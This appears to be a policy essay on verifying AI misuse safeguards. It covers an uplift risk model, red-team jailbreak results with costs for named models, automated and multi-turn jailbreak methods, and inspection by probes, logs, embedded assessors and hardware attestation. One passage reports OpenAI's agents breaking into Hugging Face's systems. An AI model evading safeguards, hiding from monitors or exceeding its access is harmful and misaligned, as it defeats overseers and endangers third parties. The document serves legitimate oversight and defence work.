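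The imaginary developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to stop newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-team member who finds a jailbreak in the morning could get answers to the entire set of requests by the evening, while a real attacker, who also has laboratory work to do, might use only a few answers before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore also makes repairs whenever a member has obtained as many answers as an attacker could use in a day.

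### Turning effort into risk

To decide whether a given amount of effort is enough, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model. People differ in how long they will persist, so if an attempt takes longer, fewer people will finish it. The model calculates risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral runs over all possible lengths of time, and

- R is the expected harm per year;
- a is the expected number of attempts per year;
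- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt;
- t is the time a person invests in an attempt;
- f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how persistence varies among the people who try;
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time t.

The integral is the chance of success averaged over patient and impatient attackers. The success probability p is the only part that depends on the AI system. It is p_none if nobody has deployed one, p_pre if the model has no safeguards and p_post if it has them. The uplift from the safeguarded model, U, is the difference between two risks:

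U = R_post − R_none

The red team's results enter through the last equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has completed, Q is the number a novice makes per day with an unsafeguarded model, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards for those r requests. The requests take r/Q days without safeguards, and safeguards delay the attacker from reaching the same chance of success by E(r) days. In the full model, E(r) is a random variable because some people find jailbreaks faster than others.

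Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project requires 200 requests. At 10 a day they take 20 days, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days. Five people a year attempt the project. Half of them would persist for 20 days, but only a tenth for 80. Anyone who completes the requests has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. Without an AI system, the project would take 150 days, and one person in fifty would persist that long. Setting D to 1 expresses the risk in successful attacks per year.

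| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 150 | 2% | 5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Model with safeguards | 80 | 10% | 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 |

The safeguards cut the risk from one success every four years to one every twenty, or 0.05 per year. The remaining uplift is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 successes per year.

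The paper's equation for R_none contains p_pre, a misprint for p_none, which the paper defines for this case. With the same numbers, the printed equation would make the baseline 0.25 and the uplift 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20, so releasing a safeguarded model would appear to prevent attacks that would otherwise have happened. Replacing p_pre with p_none makes the equation agree with the paper's description of the method.

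An inspector can check E(r) much better than the other quantities, because the red team measures it and another team could repeat the measurement. Estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' persistence come from surveys of experts, and there are hardly any data to correct them. If 30% of attackers, instead of 10%, would persist for 80 days, the risk would triple to 0.15 with no change in the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is better than no model, but advise caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to its details.

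A developer that chose its own values could probably reach whatever conclusion it wanted. A regulator could prevent this by setting the uncertain values for everyone, much as building codes set the wind speed that engineers must design for. Developers would then compete only on E(r), which testers can measure. The official values might be wrong, but they would be public, so experts could dispute them without access to any company's secrets.

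### When somebody publishes a jailbreak

A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy reduces E(r) to almost zero. In the example, the project would again take about 20 days and the risk would return to 0.25, so a certificate issued the day before the jailbreak appeared would be badly wrong.

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing while the model is in service, and let the team search the internet for jailbreaks as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then tested it with a simulation in which all safeguards suddenly fail. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because new attackers needed time to finish.

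Attackers who have already started would need less time. In the hypothetical example, an attacker has completed about 100 requests by day 40. The published jailbreak would let them complete the other 100 in ten days, so a response after a month would come too late to stop them. Clymer and colleagues leave threats that take only a few days as an open problem. For slower threats, an inspector could compare the date a jailbreak became known with the date the developer fixed it, and could also order a practice run.

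The safety case must also support the claim that the safeguards will remain in place. The example offers the developer's own commitments and a judgment that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. An inspector would need better evidence for this claim and for the assumption that the red team attacked the same system the public uses.

### How long real systems have lasted

The AI Security Institute has measured how long it takes to evade the safeguards on real products. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), testers posed as attackers and found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

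The time needed to find a universal jailbreak has risen sharply for some models. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, which worked on 98% of harmful biology requests. On the newer one, an expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to develop a new attack, which worked on 89%. This is good evidence that a company can make attacks much harder within half a year, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about the industry's average progress.

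Other comparisons by the institute show that this progress has been uneven. On one model, finding a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. Across the models in a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them, which a law can require.

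In the uplift model's hypothetical example, the safeguards delayed the attacker by 60 days because evading them took time for every request. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker does most of that work only once. An attacker as skilled as the institute's expert, who took seven hours to develop one, would need one extra working day and finish on day 21. But if the developer detected and repaired each jailbreak within a day, the attacker could make only 10 requests with each one and would need 20 of them. At seven hours each, that adds 140 hours, or about 18 working days. Monitoring and quick repairs can therefore matter more than making each jailbreak take a few more hours to develop. The institute also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack, although a novice could copy a published one.

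The AI Security Institute listed no second edition of the report in late November 2026, so these are still its latest combined figures. Its individual tests in 2026 do not suggest that the strongest systems have become secure. In February the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the spring it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

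Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength. If software does most of the searching, an attacker's budget may matter more than their skill or patience. Someone with the right program might need only money to get past a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break.

### Four companies, one set of attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit AI research organisation in California, published a test that measures robustness in dollars. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a tool that recombines them automatically. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under identical conditions. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and estimated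 the cost of finding one with their tool.

Developing an attack that worked in every field cost $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok that covered only cybersecurity cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method, if any exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. Some parts of the attacks that worked on the weaker models came from public forums, where the researchers think a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

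Rohin Shah, who directs work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security". He said that jailbreaks differ in severity and that Google applies several layers of protection. He is right about severity, because a jailbroken model can comply but give answers that are wrong or useless to a beginner, and the institute gives the same warning about its own figures. But all four models faced the same attacks, so this objection would explain the gap only if Gemini's answers were much less dangerous than they appeared. Google could support that explanation by letting an outside specialist grade the answers.

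The $14,000 is far more than $58, but it is within the budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who may have up to $30,000. That person would still need a tool like FAR.AI's, and the estimate is a lower bound, so the true cost could be much higher. Even so, a regulator could not conclude from this test that even the two best systems were beyond a lone attacker's budget.

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so a company that fell short could hardly claim that meeting it was technically impossible. The standard would work well as a floor for a safeguard duty, but FAR.AI says that meeting it does not certify a model as secure. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret, which should make it harder for developers to prepare only for the test.

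### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack refutes the claim that the safeguards hold, once someone has checked the answers it produced. If an attack fails, the system may be strong, or the attackers may have been unskilled, poorly paid, short of time or looking for weaknesses in the wrong place.

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak parts and another 500 guided by experts. If none of the 1,000 random combinations works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations would. That bound doesn't cover attacks made from other parts. Within a week of FAR.AI's announcement, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with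 cyberattacks. Someone who had worked on research matching FAR.AI's test co-wrote the article. It also mentions an alleged, narrower cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the only other system that held in FAR.AI's test, which led the US government to shut down access to that model days after its launch.

Longer testing gives more assurance, but the gain is slow. Suppose a certain kind of tester takes m hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and every hour of work has the same chance of success. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then e^(−T/m), which is 5% when m is about T/3. So after T hours without a success, an inspector can be 95% confident that m is at least T/3.

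Anthropic's prototype classifier survived an estimated 4,720 hours of attack in its first bounty programme, which puts m at no less than about 1,600 hours, or most of a working year for one person. But 10,000 users trying for an hour each would find about six universal jailbreaks if m were exactly 1,600, and if even one of those users posted the result, others could use it. The estimate also favours the developer because it treats all hours of attack as equal. A few exceptional attackers find most of the serious flaws, and they may not have joined the programme.

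A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that m was at least 1,000 hours would need 3,000 hours of skilled work without a single success. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, the test would cost $600,000. A developer with four deployment configurations would have to pay for four tests and repeat them after major changes. The largest companies could afford this, but the cost would limit how often a regulator could require the tests, and smaller developers could reasonably complain.

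The inspector would also need to know what happened during the failed attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that testers keep every prompt and response in order, along with the stopping rules, the resources used and the calls that failed. Testers should also send the original request, unchanged, as many times as the attack was allowed to try. If an attack succeeds once in five attempts, the technique may not be the reason, because the model might also have answered the original request if asked five times.

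### Making the results comparable

Two honest testers can report very different figures for the same model if they use different attack formats or model settings. *Proprietary Problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells security products, compares attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single-message attacks and 24.68% of conversation attacks succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 18.10% and 73.35%. The success rate against Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations than in single messages. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversation attacks by about 45 points. A developer free to choose the format could pick the one that made its model look safer.

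The term "universal jailbreak" has no fixed meaning. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of the requests in one field. Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as those from unrestricted access, while Anthropic's bounty programme accepted answers with half as much detail. A law that banned deployment once someone found a universal jailbreak would have to choose one definition, and that choice could determine whether a company had broken the law.

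*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial model for common reporting. Drawing on consultation with 23 experts, it proposes what developers should disclose about their evaluations of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. In June 2026 GovAI published seven recommendations that extend this kind of reporting to safeguards against biological misuse.

GovAI wants companies to report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily testers got past the safeguards and how well the model performed afterwards, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable and so less useful to an attacker. Companies would give separate results for each major deployment configuration. They would explain how their safeguards become stricter as a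 model's biological uplift grows, and how they reassess those safeguards when someone discovers a new weakness. They would also offer vetted scientists access to capable models, with extra oversight wherever they relaxed the restrictions.

An international group is working on how to interpret such results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, convene it with technical input from SecureBio. Its participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological evaluations. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* lists a shared reporting template among the group's first planned products. In a planned exercise, all participants will use the same finding to make a decision about safeguards or release. If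 they disagree, the group will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or tolerated different amounts of risk.

According to NTI, a safeguard test provides evidence about particular controls in a particular configuration, but it cannot show that the underlying model lacks the dangerous ability. A developer that passed such a test therefore could not use the result to prove to an inspector that its model would be harmless if the safeguards failed. NTI also says that neither safeguard tests nor studies of capability or uplift directly measure biological risk.

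The group has little power. It will not certify models, audit companies or exchange private test questions, and it works only with published information. Its membership is secret. These limits probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to take part. A common template would be useful to any treaty between their governments, although the template alone does not require companies to fill it in.

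GovAI sketches how evaluators might combine results into composite "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. When an attacker has to pass several barriers one after another, evaluators can add up the delays, so a strong barrier can make up for a weak one. When the attacker can choose between routes, they should count only the easiest. If the public service would delay an attacker by 60 days but a forged application for trusted access would take a week, the safeguard level should be based on the one-week delay. Averaging the two would make the system look several times stronger than it is.

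Evaluators cannot yet calculate such a level with much confidence. GovAI concedes that today's tests focus on model-level safeguards and leave out parts of the set, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Its framework for testing the whole set is preliminary and consists mainly of questions for evaluators to answer. A regulator could begin to answer them by submitting false applications and planting accounts, then entering the resulting delays into a model like Clymer and colleagues'. Until somebody does this regularly, a published safeguard level would mostly describe how well the model and its classifiers resist clever prompts, even though a patient attacker might find it easier to gain access with a false application.

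## Showing that the inspected system is the one in service

After a red team finishes testing, the developer can raise a classifier's threshold, exempt a customer or replace the model, and outsiders may see no sign of it. SecureBio noticed that refusal rates had shifted between May and July 2026 only because it repeated its test.

Most such changes are probably accidental. An engineer fixes one error and introduces another, or a team launches a product before anyone connects it to the classifiers. A company whose safeguards have drifted usually wants to know, so it has reason to help an inspector look. Deliberate substitution is harder to handle, because the company shows the inspector a well-protected system and gives some users a different one. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. An AI developer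 could have a similar motive, since false alarms annoy paying customers.

A method that detects unintended changes to a system may miss deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes four assurance levels for outside audits, from a review of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

### Probes through ordinary accounts

The least intrusive method is to send test requests from accounts that look like any other customer's, without warning the company. Suppose the filters are off for a random 1% of requests. The probability that all 300 test requests would meet a working filter is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an inspector who sent that many would find the gap about 95% of the time.

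Real gaps in filtering are rarely random. If the filters are off for 1% of accounts, 300 probes from ten accounts count as only ten observations and have about a 10% chance of including an unfiltered account. The inspector would need about 300 accounts to do as well as before. If the filters instead fail for seven hours in a month, also about 1% of the time, 300 probes in one afternoon would almost certainly miss the failure, but 300 spread at random over the month would probably catch it.

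Sending more probes does not help if the unfiltered accounts belong to customers the inspector cannot imitate, such as a government agency or a large firm with its own contract. The inspector could choose customers at random from the billing records and ask them to send the probes. But a customer who had negotiated weaker filters would have little reason to cooperate.

A cheating company may also recognise the probes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the US research organisation RAND, warns that a company could identify testers by their prompts or internet addresses and fake the results, although it adds that this may be difficult. Inspectors can make themselves harder to identify by varying their wording, location and means of payment. Even if the result is genuine, a model's answer to a dangerous question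 does not by itself show whether somebody removed a safeguard or the safeguard was never good enough.

### Records of every change

To find the cause, the inspector needs to know what the company was running at that moment. A safeguard duty could require the company to log every change to a model, classifier, threshold or list of exempt customers.

The company could protect this log against later editing with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same one. Each night the company would send the regulator the string for the whole log. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents from it, but if the company later rewrote an entry, the log would no longer match the string the regulator had received.

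Such a log makes probes more useful. If a dangerous request gets through while the log lists the classifier as on, the inspector can run the same exchange through a stored copy of the classifier. If the copy blocks it, either the log is wrong or the request never reached the classifier.

A log omits any change that nobody entered, and even a correct entry can mislead. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a setting that could make the software mislabel the agents' traffic, so that the monitoring was much less likely to cover it. A log that listed the monitoring as switched on would have been accurate even when the monitoring missed that traffic.

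Somebody therefore has to compare the log with the live system. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes auditors who work within the company but report directly to its board and have unrestricted access to internal information. They could compare the two every week with little added risk to trade secrets, and would probably catch much of the unintended drift. But a regulator could not rely on them to expose a substitution that the board had approved.

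### Assessors inside the company

Developers now largely decide how much outside assessors can see. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get little time, limited information and limited access to the model.

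*Embedded Assessments*, published by GovAI in September 2026, proposes instead that independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents like that of employees who assess the same risks. In the first trial, at Anthropic, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

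In the second trial, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators planned two days on site and needed six. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

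Both trials covered the companies' internal use of AI, which is also the paper's main subject, so they provide no evidence about the safeguards applied to public use. But the same access would work well for inspecting those safeguards. An assessor could pick a customer at random, follow a request through the live system, and note which version of the classifier scored it and at what threshold. If the threshold differed from the certified one, the assessor could ask the engineer about the change.

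Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence to visits. A company can prepare for a visit on a fixed date, and a visit after a major change depends on the company reporting the change. Unannounced visits avoid both problems but are hard to organise, because assessors need vetting, company laptops and supervised access. Visits also leave gaps. If assessors come every three months, a filter that fails the day after they leave can stay off until they return. US regulators keep resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and examiners at the largest banks, partly to avoid such gaps.

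In *send them in*, Anton Leicht argues more broadly that a few outsiders should always be present in an AI company, reading its logs and internal messages and questioning its executives, because safety questions do not divide neatly into separate models or products. This applies to safeguards too, since a decision to exempt a whole class of customers could affect several models and appear in none of their test reports.

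In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such assessors on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access. These promises are voluntary, so a company that meant to deceive an inspector could decline to make one or limit what the assessors see. Staff may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that assessors can't read. Assessors who stay for years may come to sympathise with their hosts, although rotating them and having colleagues elsewhere review their findings would help. The most important limitation is that a few assessors can watch only the systems they know about.

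### What the hardware can sign

Attestation gives the inspector evidence that does not depend on the company's word. It uses a trusted execution environment, a region of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs there. When a program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. The inspector can then remotely check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on how well the environment is built, whether the list of approved fingerprints is current, and how far the inspector trusts the manufacturer.

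Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this method to connect a test result to the model that later answers users. Their procedure at the University of Cambridge works as follows:

1. The protected environment starts a program that anyone can inspect, creates an encryption key and issues a signed statement about both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see the other's material.
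3. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. It publishes a signed statement in a public log that links the fingerprints of the model, test code and questions to that result.
5. When a user later opens a session, another protected environment fetches the statement and takes the fingerprint of the model that the developer has loaded. If the fingerprints differ, it stops. If they match, each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

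A user who received a dangerous answer could take the signed record to a regulator, and the developer could not plausibly claim that another model produced the answer. The method would also catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. To fit the model into the protected memory, they had to compress it by storing its parameters with less precision. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a higher-precision version on an ordinary graphics processor. The compressed model produced toxic text in 2.4% of the relevant tests, and the higher-precision version did so in 2.6%.

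The prototype generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor, so a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment and $0.12 on the graphics processor, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics processor with an unprotected conventional processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that built-in protection on graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times, but in 2025 they reported that this protection did not extend across several processors, which the largest models require.

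The procedure also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model derives from the full one. That may be good enough for a general benchmark, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate about safeguards, because compression could change which requests a model refuses.

### Attesting the filters as well as the model

The published procedure covers the model, the test code and the test data, but not the classifiers around the model. The same signed statement would therefore have applied to both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the same parameters.

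In 2024 Anka Reuel and colleagues listed how to enforce the attachment of filters to a model as an open question in technical AI governance. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They place a small program around an AI agent. Every message to and from the agent passes through this program, which calls the filter. The hardware takes the program's fingerprint before the developer loads the agent, and the agent itself can remain secret. The user can get a signed statement with each reply that this program handled it.

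In simulated attacks, the check detected all ten attempts to alter the filter's code and all 200 attempts to alter the signed statement or the reply. Filtering and generating a reply took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one, but that was still only 19 cents.

But the classifier ran on an outside company's servers. The signature proved that the program had sent the text there and handled the reply according to its rules, but not which classifier had scored the text. In the experiment, the classifier caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and about four in ten of its warnings were false. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. Their method can show that a safeguard is in operation but not that it is effective.

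Their design also requires the filter's code to be public so that users can work out the expected fingerprint, which lets a dishonest developer practise defeating the filter. A regulator could avoid this by examining a classifier in private and publishing only its fingerprint. The signed program would have to include the thresholds and the list of exemptions, because a certified classifier with its threshold at the maximum blocks nothing. *KNOX* (2026), a design for confining AI agents, similarly signs the policy for a task together with the user's prompt, the applicable regulations and the other inputs from which it derived the policy, so that nobody can later substitute a looser one.

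Developers would have work to do before any of this could support an inspection. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that many deployments attest how a machine started up but leave the model out of the fingerprint. It adds that attestation only shifts the inspector's trust to the hardware's manufacturer. Chips have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type.

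Attestation works well when users want the protection and will complain if the signature is missing. But misuse safeguards restrict the user, and someone who has obtained an unfiltered model has no reason to report that its answers are unsigned. The inspector must therefore check for signatures and also establish that no unsigned service exists.

### Declared and undeclared systems

Baker and colleagues build their framework around that second task. They wrote it for agreements between states about the largest AI systems, and it had not yet been formally peer reviewed. An inspector has to establish that the AI work a company or country declares complies with the rules, and that there is no undeclared work. Declared work complies if the declaration is accurate and the system passes the required tests. To rule out undeclared work, the inspector has to account for the use of known data centres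 and look for hidden ones.

A sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. If an inspector has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 10% chance of finding a second, undeclared service, the cheat will run the undeclared service, and the chance of catching them is about 10%. Better attestation of the declared service would hardly raise that chance.

The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all these tasks by itself. They differ greatly in how soon inspectors could use them.

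| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Needs research, and possibly new chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show more computing than the company declared | Needs research, sensors and trusted computers |
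| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence with their own agencies | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

The technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could use signed software records while they develop more trustworthy hardware. These records can show how somebody used a chip but cannot prevent uses that break the agreement.

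Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and they work better when more people know about a violation. Suppose that each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is over 99% if a hundred people know, but 14% if three do. These methods are therefore more likely to expose the training of a secret frontier model, which takes a large staff, than the switching off of a classifier for one customer, which might take three people.

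The sensors are also less able to detect small workloads. Baker and colleagues deal mainly with work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they concede that a leading model might be dangerous even at a small scale. If a company had 100,000 chips and the power readings were accurate to within 2%, the work of up to 2,000 chips could go undetected. An unfiltered service for a few dozen customers would need far fewer. Only the chip features and the network taps might detect something that small, and neither is ready.

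The paper also cautions that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Suppose a treaty required every answer to pass through a classifier that blocks 95% of a fixed set of test questions. Inspectors might one day confirm this for every chip in a country, but they would still not know whether the questions resembled what an attacker would ask.

### Trade secrets and access to the weights

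Developers can reasonably object that the deeper methods expose their most valuable secrets. An assessor in the office may learn how a company trains its models, which would be valuable to competitors. Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) would be worse, because the thief could train the refusals away and run the model without classifiers. An inspection that led to such a theft might do more harm than the drift it was meant to find. The Royal United Services Institute, a British security research institute, has set out the security risks of different kinds of outside access and the controls that could reduce them, in a study supported by Google (RUSI 2026).

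One reply is that a safeguards inspector rarely needs a copy of the weights. The company can compute the fingerprint on its own machines while the inspector watches, and most of the other evidence is settings, logs and the system's responses to test requests.

Other industries have found ways to let inspectors see secrets when they need to. In US patent cases, the other side's experts may have to read source code on the owner's secured computers, without taking copies. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an assessor could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

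Technology can reduce the exposure further. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used protected hardware to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded computing cluster for rival states that distrust each other's chips. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while the developer would guard the room and control what left it. If only the word "pass" or "fail" could leave, nobody could use the output to smuggle out a model.

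Such a narrow channel would also stop inspectors from following up on unexpected findings. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood had to ask how the company had assembled its data, and then request a fuller set of transcripts. A one-word result might be enough to confirm that a known classifier is running, but it would not have led METR to the mislabelled traffic at Anthropic, which nobody knew to test for.

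Companies also worry about what inspectors will find. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a plaintiff suing an AI developer might similarly ask for an inspector's notes. While inspections are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them run this risk, which is an argument for making them compulsory. Publication also needs rules. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues would let a company remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would require assessors to say whether the missing material affects their conclusions. For example, a company could remove a classifier's design from the public report, but not the fact that the classifier had been off for a week.

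## How the duty could be written and who could inspect it

The wording of the law determines what an inspector has to find out. A legislature could require particular safeguards, set a test result that safeguards must achieve, or make the developer convince a regulator that its system is safe enough.

| Form | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Named components | "The developer shall run an input classifier and an output classifier on all public traffic." |
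| Measured performance | "The safeguards shall withstand 1,000 hours of attack by expert testers without a universal jailbreak." |
| Safety case | "The developer shall not release a model until the regulator accepts its argument, with evidence, that the safeguards keep the risk of weapons misuse below the permitted level." |

### Naming the components

The clause on classifiers is the easiest to enforce. An inspector can compare the classifier's logs with the billing records, send harmless test phrases, and report whether the developer complies. A small developer would also know exactly what to build or buy.

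A law that specifies a particular safeguard design could become outdated within a year. Suppose a legislature had copied Anthropic's 2025 design, which used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. By early 2026 the company had described a cheaper successor that scores whole exchanges instead. A literal reading of the law could have required the company to keep the older design. Drafters could avoid this by describing the safeguard's function, such as "a component that checks every exchange and can stop it", but inspectors would then have to decide which components qualify.

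A company could also comply while blocking almost nothing by setting the classifier's threshold very high or training it on a few obvious examples. The law could add a minimum catch rate, but the clause would then become a performance standard, and inspectors would need a test set.

### Measuring the performance

A performance standard leaves the design to the developer, who can therefore switch to a better classifier without violating it. The inspector checks the test result, who the testers were, what they were allowed to try, and whether the developer changed the system during the test.

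A thousand hours of expert work becomes a weaker test once attackers can automate the search, so an agency should be able to raise the figure without new legislation. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead leave such changes to Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require federal testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any new definition would need a joint resolution.

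Developers could game the standard by repeating the test and submitting only the best result. Suppose expert testers need 500 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and every hour has the same chance of success. The system would still pass a 1,000-hour test about 14% of the time. A developer that commissioned five such tests would get at least one pass about half the time. The law should therefore make developers register each test before it starts and report every result.

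### How Volkswagen passed

A company can also make its product behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The cars' software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A developer could recognise an inspector's requests in much the same way.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve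 its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

The European Union responded by adding road tests to its approval process in 2017. The equivalent for AI is to test the service from ordinary accounts throughout the year.

US law also covered the software directly. It banned "defeat devices", components that weaken emission controls in normal driving, and required manufacturers to declare anything that could alter those controls. Regulators could therefore act against the undeclared software as well as the excess emissions. A safeguard duty could likewise ban any setting that treats suspected inspectors differently and require developers to declare every exemption. An engineer told to write such a setting would then know it was illegal, and whistleblowers would have something definite to report.

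### Judging a safety case

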